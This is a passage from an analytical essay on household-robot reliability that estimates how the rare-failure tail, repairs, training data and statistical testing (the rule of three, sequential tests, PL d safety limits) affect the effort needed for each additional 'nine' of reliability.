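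The store also exposed failures that tests of separate parts had missed. When an item was out of easy reach, the robot drove sideways to get closer and turned its head to keep the item in view. Each behavior made sense on its own, but turning the head while driving sideways skewed the camera image and made the robot much more likely to misjudge or miss the item.

These records don't show how long a robot's tail of rare failures is, because they sort failures into broad categories. "Control system" might cover one bad connector or 50 unrelated bugs. Sometimes a single improvement removes most of the failures in a category, as when Motional made its cars better at changing lanes. To apply Good and Turing's method, engineers would need to know the number of distinct causes and how often each occurred.

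### Why a home has so many rare failures

Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* calls the home one of the most chaotic places a robot can work, with conditions that change by the day or even the minute. Agility also expects people to want many more kinds of task from a robot at home than in a factory. The company sells humanoids to factories and warehouses, so it has an interest in presenting homes as a later market, but simple arithmetic supports its point.

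Suppose there are 142 conditions that each occur in one task in 1,000, such as a wet floor, a cat on the counter or a lamp with a failing bulb. If they occur independently, they form about 10,000 pairs, and each pair occurs in about one task in a million. A robot that could handle every condition alone but none of the pairs would fail at about 1% of its tasks, in 10,000 different ways. These failures make up the tail in the household example, and none of them involves anything that would surprise a person. A real robot would handle most of the pairs. Some pairs would also be much more common than one in a million, because some conditions tend to occur together, such as a toddler in the home and toys on the floor.

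Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign, but a car should stop and then drive on in the first, and wait in the second until the worker turns the sign around. Homes are full of similar distinctions. A towel on the bathroom floor is usually laundry, unless the dog is asleep on it or somebody put it there to soak up a leak.

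The background can matter as much as the object. Koopman's slides describe a vision system that failed to detect a person next to a light pole. In a home, a robot might fail to detect a child in a dark jumper in front of a dark sofa, and only in the evening. Children and pets also react to the robot. A cat may jump into the laundry basket because the robot has just filled it with warm clothes.

Conditions also change with the time of year. Bishop and Bloomfield consider software whose users switch between different kinds of use. Each new kind can cause a burst of failures, because engineers have not yet had a chance to find the faults that matter in it. If the same kinds of use keep coming back, the long-run average recovers. Christmas trees would appear in thousands of the fleet's homes within a few weeks, and engineers who improved the robot in January would have to wait until December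 to see how well the repair worked in service. Other changes are permanent, such as when families buy furniture, babies learn to walk, or manufacturers redesign their packaging, so new failure modes appear while engineers are still repairing the old ones.

The robot also changes as its gripper pads wear smooth, its joints loosen and grease collects on its camera. Brooks stresses that a robot depends on forces and exact positions, and that no engineers will be standing by on "the 8,354th attempt to do the same thing". A movement that worked 8,353 times can fail on the next attempt because a worn finger closes two millimetres too late.

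### Repairs that fail or cause new failures

Bishop and Bloomfield's basic model assumes that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. This is reasonable for a small correction to ordinary software but doubtful for a learned controller. The same network may handle wine glasses and fold towels, so retraining it to handle the glasses could also change how it folds towels.

Even a small side effect can make repairing a rare failure mode do more harm than good. The repair prevents one failure a day across the fleet. If the retrained controller also fails at one additional task in 100,000, it adds ten failures a day. The team would have trouble noticing the increase, since 10,000 daily failures would vary by about 100 from day to day through chance alone. Repairing a common mode is much safer because it prevents 9,000 failures a day, far more than the ten that the same side effect would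 add.

Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that a faulty repair makes little difference in the long run, because further use exposes the new fault just as it exposed the old one. Their argument holds if faulty repairs are occasional. It doesn't apply to a company that retrains its controller every month and introduces new faults each time, because new faults keep arriving before use has exposed all the earlier ones.

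Sometimes retraining doesn't remove even the original failure. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from camera image to movement, but he calls this speculation. School buses are common, but the selection effect removes common failures only if engineers can repair them. The remaining failures are therefore a mixture of rare ones and common ones that are hard to repair.

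### When the tail is not yet the main problem

Figure's humanoid failed 44% of the time in unfamiliar homes, so it almost certainly still has common failures. If rare modes made it fail 1% of the time, as they do for the household robots, they would cause only about one in 44 of its failures. Improving its grip on the duvet would help far more than fixing every rare mode. In the household example, rare modes cause most failures only once the success rate has passed 98%. Robots that fold towels or napkins for businesses may have reached that stage, but general-purpose robots in homes have not.

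Dangerous failures are different, because even a rare one can happen far too often. Suppose that one of the 10,000 rare modes makes the robot swing a pan of hot oil towards a person next to it. If this happens once in a million tasks and each robot does ten tasks an hour, it happens once in 100,000 robot-hours, or once a day in the fleet. That is ten times the highest dangerous failure rate allowed for a PL d safety function. A manufacturer can wait to deal with a rare mode that makes the robot drop socks, but it has to deal with the hot oil mode before it sells the robot, even if thousands of other modes are more common.

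Rare failures may also have fewer separate causes than they appear to. Koopman's team once tested an early vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A missed child in a yellow raincoat and a missed road worker in a yellow vest would look unrelated in an incident log, but adding training images of people in yellow might fix both.

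If the 10,000 rare cases in the household example came from only 100 causes, each cause would spoil one task in 10,000. Each would occur about 100 times a day across the fleet, and adding the next nine of reliability would take 90 repairs instead of 9,000. Figure's results give some reason to hope for this. Pretraining roughly halved its robot's failure rate across three different chores, without anyone repairing the failures one at a time. Many of those failures probably had the same cause: the controller had been trained on too few homes and objects. It is unclear whether more varied data would help as much at 99% reliability, where the failures it can prevent may already be gone.

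A rare event can also be much worse when it makes many robots fail at once. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* observes that robotaxis' inexperience with events such as power cuts might not matter while only a few dozen are on the road. Waymo had far more than that by the time of the San Francisco blackout.

Engineers can't count causes from a list of incidents alone, because they learn which failures share a cause only when one repair removes several. They can check for this by rerunning the recorded "miscellaneous" failures after each repair. If fixing one typically fixes 50 others, the robot has far fewer failure modes than one would guess from its log.

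## How much more work does each tenfold cut in failures take?

Andrej Karpathy led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that his team gained two or three nines in those five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. Brooks allows ten years for each nine after the third. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a handbook for people who run internet services, warns that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous step.

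Karpathy's claim is about work, Brooks's is about years and Google's is about money. A company that keeps hiring could gain one nine per decade, as Brooks expects, while each nine costs several times as much as the last. Whether each nine also takes more work than the last depends mainly on how quickly failure modes become rarer down the ranked list.

### Repairs and exposure

Assume for now that engineers repair each failure mode perfectly the first time it appears. To cut failures tenfold, they must then repair enough modes, and they need enough exposure, meaning tasks or hours of observed operation, for those modes to appear.

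Suppose each failure mode is half as frequent as the one before. The most common mode then causes as many failures as all the rarer ones combined, so fixing it halves the failure rate, and about 3.3 such fixes cut the rate tenfold. The next modes are ten times rarer, so finding them takes ten times as many hours of robot operation. In this case, Karpathy's claim holds for the engineers' work but not for the robots' hours.

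If failure frequencies follow a power law, the mode at rank *k* has frequency *f*₁ / *k*ᵃ, and all the modes beyond rank *k* have a combined frequency of roughly *f*₁ · *k*¹⁻ᵃ / (*a* − 1). To cut this combined frequency tenfold, engineers must fix 10^(1/(*a*−1)) times as many modes. The rarest of these occurs 10^(*a*/(*a*−1)) times less often than the rarest one fixed before, so finding it takes that many times as much exposure. With *a* = 2, each tenfold cut takes 10 times as many repairs as the last and 100 times the exposure. With *a* = 1.5, it takes 100 times the repairs and 1,000 times the exposure.

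The table applies this to the household fleet, starting from a 10% failure rate. Each time listed is how long the fleet must work, on average, to encounter the rarest repaired failure mode once.

| Task success | Each mode half as frequent | Frequency falls as 1/rank² | Frequency falls as 1/rank^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 repairs, seconds | 6 repairs, seconds | 59 repairs, 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 7 repairs, under a minute | 61 repairs, 37 minutes | 5,900 repairs, 12 days |
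| 99.99% | 10 repairs, 6 minutes | 610 repairs, 6 days | 590,000 repairs, 32 years |

For a fleet this large, repairs usually hold up the third nine more than exposure does. If a repair costs $10,000, the fourth nine costs about $33,000 under the halving pattern and $5.5 million under the 1/rank² pattern. The fourth nine would save about $550,000 a year in remote help, so a company with the halving pattern would make the repairs at once, while one with the 1/rank² pattern might never make them.

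For a small manufacturer with ten robots instead of 10,000, the six days in the table become 16 years. Each additional nine can still take a steady decade, as Brooks describes, if total exposure grows fast enough. Multiplying it by 100 in ten years requires growth of 58% a year, which a successful product could manage. For the 1/rank^1.5 pattern, total exposure would have to double every year.

Meeting the limit for dangerous failures would take much more work. At ten tasks an hour, PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million tasks. If a manufacturer treated every controller failure as potentially dangerous and tried to reach that rate by repairs alone, it would need four more tenfold cuts in failures after reaching 99.9% reliability. Under the 1/rank² pattern, those cuts would take about 610,000 repairs and nearly 17,000 years of fleet operation.

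### Does real software have a constant price per nine?

In some software, faults become rarer by a roughly constant ratio. Siemens saw this pattern in its communication networks software, where each fault was 0.92 to 0.96 times as frequent as the one before. At those ratios, each tenfold cut in failures, or "nine", takes between 28 and 56 repairs. The number of repairs per nine is constant, as Karpathy claims, but about ten times higher than in the halving example. Wagner and Fischer (2016) built a forecasting model on this pattern in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*. They compared its forecasts with those of four established models on data from Siemens and the US Department of Defense. Their model did consistently well, although others beat it on particular projects.

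Controlled experiments gave similar results. The second round of the experiments in *Software reliability* added six programs to the original six. The researchers corrected each program's errors as they appeared, then restored the original faulty version and started again, 50 times. Again the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line with the number of corrections. Each run turned up the errors in a different order, so a lucky sequence can't account for the result. *An experiment in software reliability*, from NASA's Langley Research Center, reports roughly the same pattern in radar tracking programs.

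But the programs in *Software reliability* each had one author and fixed specifications, and they had too few errors to show what happens after 1,000 repairs. IBM's products were much larger, with many customers using them in different ways, and they had more rare faults than the geometric pattern predicts. A household robot's software and surroundings are more like those of IBM's products.

Under a third pattern, both sides could be right about the same product. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites research suggesting that fault frequencies are log-normal, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Few faults are very common, many are of middling rarity and few are extremely rare. Each tenfold cut in failures then takes more repairs than the last until engineers pass the middle of the curve, and fewer after that.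 Engineers who have not reached the middle would see the work multiply with each cut, while those at the middle would see it stay constant.

### A limit that holds for any pattern

In their earlier work, Bishop and Bloomfield found a way to limit the failure rate without knowing the pattern at all. A mode's expected contribution after *t* tasks, *f* · e^(−*ft*), is largest when *f* = 1/*t*, where its derivative with respect to *f*, (1 − *ft*) · e^(−*ft*), is zero. At that frequency the contribution is 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. No mode can contribute more than this, whatever its frequency, so *N* modes together contribute at most

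*N* / (e*t*)

If the household robots have 10,000 failure modes left, their failure rate must be below 0.1% after 3.7 million tasks and below 0.01% after 37 million. The fleet would complete 3.7 million tasks in four days and 37 million in 37 days. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as many tasks, but the total number of repairs can never exceed 10,000.

This looks far better than the power laws, which require 100 or 1,000 times the exposure for each nine. Under those laws, engineers who go further down the list always find more modes, so there is no fixed *N* to put into the formula. The limit is useful for a product whose faults are all present at release, but less so for a home robot, where a new puppy or a new kind of bottle cap can add modes at any time. The figures of four and 37 days also assume instant repairs.

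The limit is usually pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every failure mode had the frequency that adds most to the failure rate at the time being considered. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the frequencies were spread evenly over five powers of ten, the true failure rate would be about a quarter of the limit. With that spread, each tenfold cut in failures would also take the same number of repairs.

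They checked the limit against several records, including one for a telephone exchange. Because nobody knew how many faults the exchange had, they assumed 1.5 times as many as engineers had found. The time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the limit required. It dropped late in the record, apparently when the company installed exchanges at new sites, where different settings and usage exposed new faults. A robot company that expands from apartments to farmhouses should expect a similar drop.

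A refined version of the theory, which also used the failure rate at the start of operation, predicted the exchange's improvement from about one failure a day to about one a year to within a factor of three. This improvement is about 2.6 nines, and few published records cover one product for so long.

### Growth curves from hardware tests

A robot also has motors, gears and cables, and engineers have plotted how such machines improve since the 1960s. J. T. Duane of General Electric compared failure records for five types of equipment, among them aircraft generators and a jet engine. According to the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Reliability Growth Models*, he found that the average failure rate since the start of testing fell as a power of the total test time *T*:

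average failure rate = *k* · *T*^(−α)

This is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and its slope α measures how fast reliability grows. Larry Crow of AMSAA, the US Army's systems analysis agency, later gave the line a statistical basis so that engineers could calculate margins of error. His version is called the Crow-AMSAA model.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-189C* lists slopes from past programmes. The table shows how much more work each tenfold cut in failures takes at the handbook's median slopes and at 0.4, the slope the Applied R&M Manual recommends for planning. For a slope of α, each cut multiplies the exposure by 10^(1/α) and the number of failures to investigate by 10^((1−α)/α).

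| Equipment | Slope α | Exposure for each further nine | Total failures to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 0.47 | 130 times | 13 times |
| Machines measured by time or distance | 0.32 | 1,300 times | 130 times |
| Planning value | 0.40 | 320 times | 32 times |

These slopes match power laws in the ranked list with exponents of about 1.9, 1.5 and 1.7. If robots improve as military equipment has, each tenfold cut in failures will multiply the work required, and Karpathy's view that every nine takes the same amount of work is too optimistic.

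The slope also depends on management. The Applied R&M Manual associates a slope of 0.1 with projects that pay little attention to reliability and 0.6 with vigorous testing and quick corrections. In its example, raising the average time between failures from 60 hours to 600 takes 9,000 test hours with a slope of 0.4, but only 7,600 with 0.41. Another tenfold gain at 0.4 would take about 2.8 million hours. The first gain takes much less testing partly because the starting figure is an average over the early tests, while the target is the reliability at the end of testing. The household fleet would collect 9,000 hours in less than one working hour and 2.8 million in four weeks.

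These lines are a poor guide to much larger improvements, though. The US Department of Defense estimates that equipment entered this kind of testing at 30% of its mature reliability on average, with a range from 15% to 47%. The typical programme therefore improved reliability about threefold, or half a nine. Even equipment that started at 15% gained less than one full nine (a tenfold cut in failures), so a forecast of three more nines from the same slope is mostly extrapolation.

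### When a repair only partly works

The weakest part of all these calculations is the assumption that repairs are perfect. The handbook estimates that a corrective action removed 70% of a failure mode's frequency on average, with averages for different systems ranging from 55% to 85%.

This puts a ceiling on improvement. If engineers correct a share *m* of the initial failure rate, and each correction removes a share *d* of its mode, the time between failures can grow at most by a factor of

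1 / (1 − *m* · *d*)

The handbook expects a successful programme to address 90 to 95% of the initial failure rate. With *m* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.7, correcting each mode once can cut failures by at most a factor of three. However long testing continues, a tenfold cut requires engineers to return to modes they have already corrected. A second correction of the same quality would leave 9% of a mode's original frequency, so a tenfold cut takes about two rounds of work on nearly every mode. The handbook notes that software fixes may be more effective. For a learned controller, it is harder to predict how retraining will affect a particular mode than how a thicker cable would.

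Design changes don't affect some failures, which may explain the constant low failure rate in the data of *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*. Duane's line has no such minimum rate. The minimum is easy to miss on his kind of plot, because the average time between failures since the start of testing keeps rising long after the current failure rate has stopped improving. For example, a robot that failed 100 times in its first 1,000 hours and once every 100 hours since then has an average of one failure per 53 hours after 10,000 hours and one per 92 hours after 100,000, even though it became no more reliable over that time. Engineers need to look at recent failures separately to find out whether their latest repairs helped.

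### How much data does a learned controller need for each nine?

A company can also improve a learned controller by training it on more data. If the failure rate falls as *D*^(−*b*), where *D* is the amount of data, each tenfold cut in failures takes 10^(1/*b*) times as much data.

| Exponent *b* | Effect of doubling the data on failures | Data for each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50% | 10 times |
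| 0.5 | −29% | 100 times |
| 0.33 | −21% | 1,000 times |
| 0.2 | −13% | 100,000 times |

The middle rows have the same multiples as the two power laws for repairs because collecting data is the same as finding and repairing failure modes if a controller learns to handle each situation after seeing it once.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that robots' performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. After training on demonstrations that four people collected in one afternoon, robots succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in new places.

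If an afternoon lasts four hours and labour costs $20 an hour, reaching 90% success on the two tasks cost $320. With an exponent of 0.5, reaching 99% would bring the total to $32,000, and reaching 99.9% would bring it to $3.2 million. With an exponent of 0.33, reaching 99.9% would cost $320 million. The exponent therefore affects the budget more than the collectors' wage or skill does, and nobody has measured it for household robots anywhere near 99.9%.

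More hours of data from the same kitchen would not be enough. Lin and colleagues found that the variety of places and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations, and that after a certain number in each place, more demonstrations added little. The fleet's 10,000 homes would be a better source of data than 10,000 afternoons in a laboratory, if their owners agreed to the recording.

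It is risky to take the exponent for failures from the error in predicting the next movement, even though companies can measure that error easily and it fell smoothly in Figure's experiments. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that language models' prediction error fell with an exponent of only about 0.095 as data grew. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold would take more than 30 billion times as much data. Yet language models have cut their failures on many tests tenfold with far less, because a slightly better prediction can be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one. A robot's failures could instead fall more slowly than its prediction error, because a controller may get slightly better at predicting a thousand easy movements and still drop a glass.

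### Can general models skip some of the work?

Patel raised a strong objection with Karpathy. He argued that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and into giving the cars enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, abilities that companies now get from large models trained on general data. If he's right, bringing AI to a new field should be more like taking a working robotaxi to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

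An ordinary repair removes one failure mode from the ranked list, whereas a better general model may make every mode rarer at once. If each new model halved the frequency of every mode, 3.3 new models would cut failures tenfold, no matter how long the tail of rare modes was. Figure's pretraining roughly halved the failure rate, from 92% to 44%, without anyone having to list the failures first.

Karpathy doubted how much ability companies get from large models without extra work, because the models are still fallible and have gaps that nobody fully understands. But he accepted part of the argument, saying that a special-purpose system such as a self-driving car may in some ways be harder to build because its abilities don't follow from a more general system.

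The two men were mainly discussing software that does office work, and Karpathy thinks physical machines are far harder. A general model may recognise a wine glass it has never seen, but it can't learn from internet images how slippery that particular glass is. So Patel's argument probably holds best for failures of recognition and common sense, and less well for grip, wear and balance.

The existing evidence also comes from tasks with high failure rates, which are easier to reduce. Halving a 92% failure rate is weak evidence that the same method could halve one of 0.2%. If general models keep halving failure rates even when they are that low, household robots could reach 99.9% reliability much sooner than Brooks expects.

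### Years per nine

Brooks says his schedule is slow because it takes years to learn where a new method fails, and more years to build a product in which those failures don't recur. He has rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot within ten years of its first laboratory demonstration.

In his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) described when the technologies in his company's warehouse robots became ready. Planning a path on a map was ready 20 years ago, moving safely among people and obstacles matured over the last ten years, and building maps from camera images matured only in the last three. He listed hands with a tenth of human dexterity among the capabilities still "coming along". A household robot needs all of these, so it can't be ready until the slowest one is. By Brooks's rule, good wheels and maps don't bring a robot any closer to 99.9% if it can't yet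 handle a wet plate.

Waymo is the best public test of such schedules. Google began the project in 2009. Karpathy recalls taking a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thinking afterward that the technology was very close. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 11 years after the project began.

California requires companies to report how often a test car's automated driving disengages, either because the system fails or because the driver takes over for safety. Waymo's reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles give these approximate rates.

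| Report | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 (from September 2014) | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,000 |
| 2020 | 30,000 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |

Waymo gained almost exactly one nine in the four years between the 2015 and 2019 reports, which is slower than Karpathy's estimate for Tesla and faster than Brooks's rule. Over the same period, the total distance its cars had driven themselves on public roads grew about 15-fold, from about 1.3 million miles to 20 million. That is close to the tenfold growth of the geometric pattern and far below the 100-fold or more that the power laws predict.

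This is encouraging, but the record is a poor measure of effort, because Waymo also drove billions of miles in simulation and had some discretion over which events to report. The last row is also a warning, because the rate got almost four times worse in 2021, when Waymo increased its driving in San Francisco, where the streets are much busier than in the suburbs. A system that moves to a new place loses some of the reliability it gained in the old one, as the makers of the telephone exchange also found.

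Crash records measure something closer to a dangerous failure. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, making the cars about 0.8 nines better than human drivers by this measure. But this is a single measurement of the service, so it doesn't show how much work the next tenfold cut would take. Improving the cars also can't prevent some of the remaining crashes, such as those in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

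Karpathy doesn't count even this as finished. To him, self-driving means cars that work at scale, cover their costs and don't need remote helpers. Waymo's cars still depend on remote helpers.

### What higher assurance costs in other industries

Aviation has the most clearly graded software requirements. Its standard, DO-178C, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. The table lists these objectives beside the highest probability per flight hour that regulators allow for the corresponding system failure on a large aircraft.

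| Software level | Worst result of a failure | Allowed probability per hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |

From Level C to Level A, the allowed probability of failure falls 10,000-fold, while DO-178C adds only nine objectives and requires six times as many independent checks. These counts don't show how much work each tenfold cut in failures takes, because the probabilities apply to the aircraft's system as a whole, which may have several computers and a mechanical backup. DO-178C does not claim that Level A software fails 10,000 times less often than Level C software. Its levels describe how carefully people must work. They don't give a price for each tenfold cut, and most of the available cost figures are consultants' estimates, not measurements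 of the same software built to two levels.

The space shuttle's flight software shows how much very high reliability can cost in total. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reported that 260 people maintained its 420,000 lines of code for $35 million a year. The last 11 versions had 17 errors between them, and Fishman estimated that commercial software of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. The shuttle software therefore had about 300 times fewer errors, or roughly 2.5 nines. This comparison relies on his estimate and counts errors rather than failures in use. No one built an ordinary version to find out how much less it would have cost.

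## How much testing does it take to prove a low failure rate?

Customers and assessors will want proof that a robot succeeds at 99.9% of tasks, and a short test can't provide it. Even a robot that fails at one task in 100 completes 20 tasks without a failure 82% of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails at each task with probability *p*, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it completes *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of passing a robot that is too unreliable, so they set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

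*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, which makes *n* about 3/*p*. So after *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of a run with no failures. It is not the probability that this robot is good enough, which also depends on what engineers knew about it before the test.

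If the robot fails once, the test has to be longer. A robot that is too unreliable can then pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one, and the two chances together must not exceed 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Success rate to prove | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
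| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 |

One failure during testing raises the number of trials required by 58%, and each additional nine of reliability raises it tenfold. This much testing is practical for task failures, because ten household robots doing 100 tasks a day each would complete 2,995 tasks in three days and 29,956 in a month.

Testers must decide how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 4,742 if they see one failure. A robot with exactly 99.9% reliability then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Extending the test after every further failure raises that probability more.

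To be likely to pass, the robot also has to be much more reliable than the claim. A robot with 99.95% reliability fails half as often as the claim allows, but it would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At 99.99%, it would do so 74% of the time. A manufacturer that wants to prove 99.9% reliability without much risk of failing the test therefore needs a robot that is about 99.99% reliable. It can improve its chances by choosing in advance the longer test that allows one failure, which a 99.99% reliable robot would pass 92% of the time.

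### Reading published success rates

Robotics laboratories seldom run close to 299 trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers typically run 10 to 60 per setting, because a person has to reset the scene each time and large controllers run slowly. If every trial succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least the figure shown in the table.

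| Perfect score | Success rate it supports |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 74% |
| 20 out of 20 | 86% |
| 50 out of 50 | 94% |
| 60 out of 60 | 95% |

A robot with a reported "100% success" rate after 20 trials could therefore still fail at one task in eight. None of these scores is enough to establish even 99% reliability ("two nines").

Companies have run longer tests, but some of these also support lower success rates than their headline figures. Sunday's robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, but a test of that size only supports a success rate of at least 98.3%. DYNA's napkin robot had about five failures in 850 attempts, which supports at least 98.8%. DYNA's robots also folded 200,000 towels for customers, enough to make sampling error very small, at least if one towel's result is independent of the next.

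### Tests that stop early

Most laboratory tests aim only to find out whether a new controller is better than an old one. In a conventional test, researchers have to fix the number of trials in advance and analyse the results only once. If the result is unclear, they can't simply add more trials, for the same reason that a manufacturer can't extend its test after a failure.

A sequential test lets researchers check the results as they arrive. Snyder's team at Toyota Research Institute and Princeton developed one called STEP for comparing two controllers. The researchers first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of naming the wrong winner. After each pair of trials, one with each controller, they compare the two success counts with a boundary calculated in advance, then either name a winner or run another pair. The boundaries divide the acceptable risk among all the checks,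 so checking often doesn't increase it. If the controllers are too similar to tell apart within the maximum number of trials, the test ends without a winner.

Snyder and colleagues found that STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. In a comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated trials. A later paper, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), extends sequential testing to scores more detailed than success or failure. For example, a score can record that a robot got three out of four towels into the basket, which may let researchers see a difference in fewer trials.

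STEP's advantage over earlier methods was greatest in the hardest comparisons, which need the most trials. Comparisons get harder as controllers become more reliable. With the usual error risks, a conventional test needs roughly 800 trials of each controller to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%, and about 8,000 of each to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%.

When a robot makes no mistakes, no stopping rule can reduce the number of trials needed to prove a low failure rate. Suppose a rule approved robots after only 1,000 perfect trials. A robot with 99.9% reliability completes 1,000 trials without failing 37% of the time, so the rule would approve it at least that often, instead of the permitted 5%. Stopping early does save trials on unreliable robots. A robot with 99% reliability first fails after 100 trials on average, and testers can then send it back to the engineers instead of completing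 all 2,995 trials.

### Three million hours for PL d

The same rule works for failures per hour. If a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when *t* is about 3/λ. PL d requires a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, so proving it at 95% confidence takes about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

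One household robot working 3,650 hours a year would need about 820 years to complete the test. A hundred robots running day and night in a laboratory would need about three years and five months. The fleet of 10,000 would need 30 days. If the function failed once in that time, the fleet would have to run for 47 days in total, with no change to the robots during that period.

But the manufacturer can get this proof only after putting robots into 10,000 homes. If the true failure rate is ten times the limit, the families will experience about 30 dangerous failures in those 30 days. The first failure would occur after one day on average, so the manufacturer could stop much sooner. To do so, it would need automatic checks to report the failure, because the owner may not notice it.

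A learned person detector has no component data from which engineers could calculate its PFHd, so they have to rely on observation. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, tried to reach the PL d limit with much less of it. Their system uses cameras to predict where a person may move, and the robot stops if its path would cross that space. They divided the dangerous failure rate into three factors:

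- The system checks the robot's path every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour.
- In recordings of human movement, the person left the predicted space in about 1.3% of predictions.
- The team placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot arm 265 billion times. In four cases the arm would have touched the person.

Multiplying cautious upper estimates of these factors gave a PFHd of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit, with 99.999% confidence. That confidence accounts only for chance variation in the team's data. All the test recordings showed one person, so they don't show how the system would handle a toddler or someone with a walking frame. Thumm and colleagues limit their claim to their own test conditions. They also note that PL d requires more than a low PFHd. Their single-channel system would need redundant hardware to meet the stricter design categories.

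### What aircraft and car testers found

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested together would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

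Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could repair faults as they appeared and forecast the rest. They took six programs that followed a favourable pattern, in which each repair cut the failure rate by a roughly constant ratio. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

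Household robots have a much easier target than flight computers. Butler and Finelli call failure rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate reliability", and all of PL d lies in that range. Their flight computer must fail 10,000 times less often than the upper limit of PL d allows. They also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system, while a manufacturer of household robots hopes to sell thousands. Their result therefore leaves open the possibility of proving PL d by testing, but it rules out using tests before a robot goes on sale to prove much lower rates, such as one fatal accident in a billion robot-hours.

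Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a perfect record says about the future. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

For *t* = *t*₀ this is one half, so after 30 days without a dangerous failure, the fleet has only an even chance of another 30. The 95% confidence in the rule of three applies instead to a ceiling on the failure rate. A fleet exactly at that ceiling would have, on average, three dangerous failures in the next 30 days.

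Regulators have dealt with this limit in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred designers from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

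*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much testing self-driving cars would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The amount of testing depends on what a company wants to prove, as the table shows. The times assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| Claim about the death rate | Miles | Time |
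|---|---|---|
| No higher than for human drivers, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
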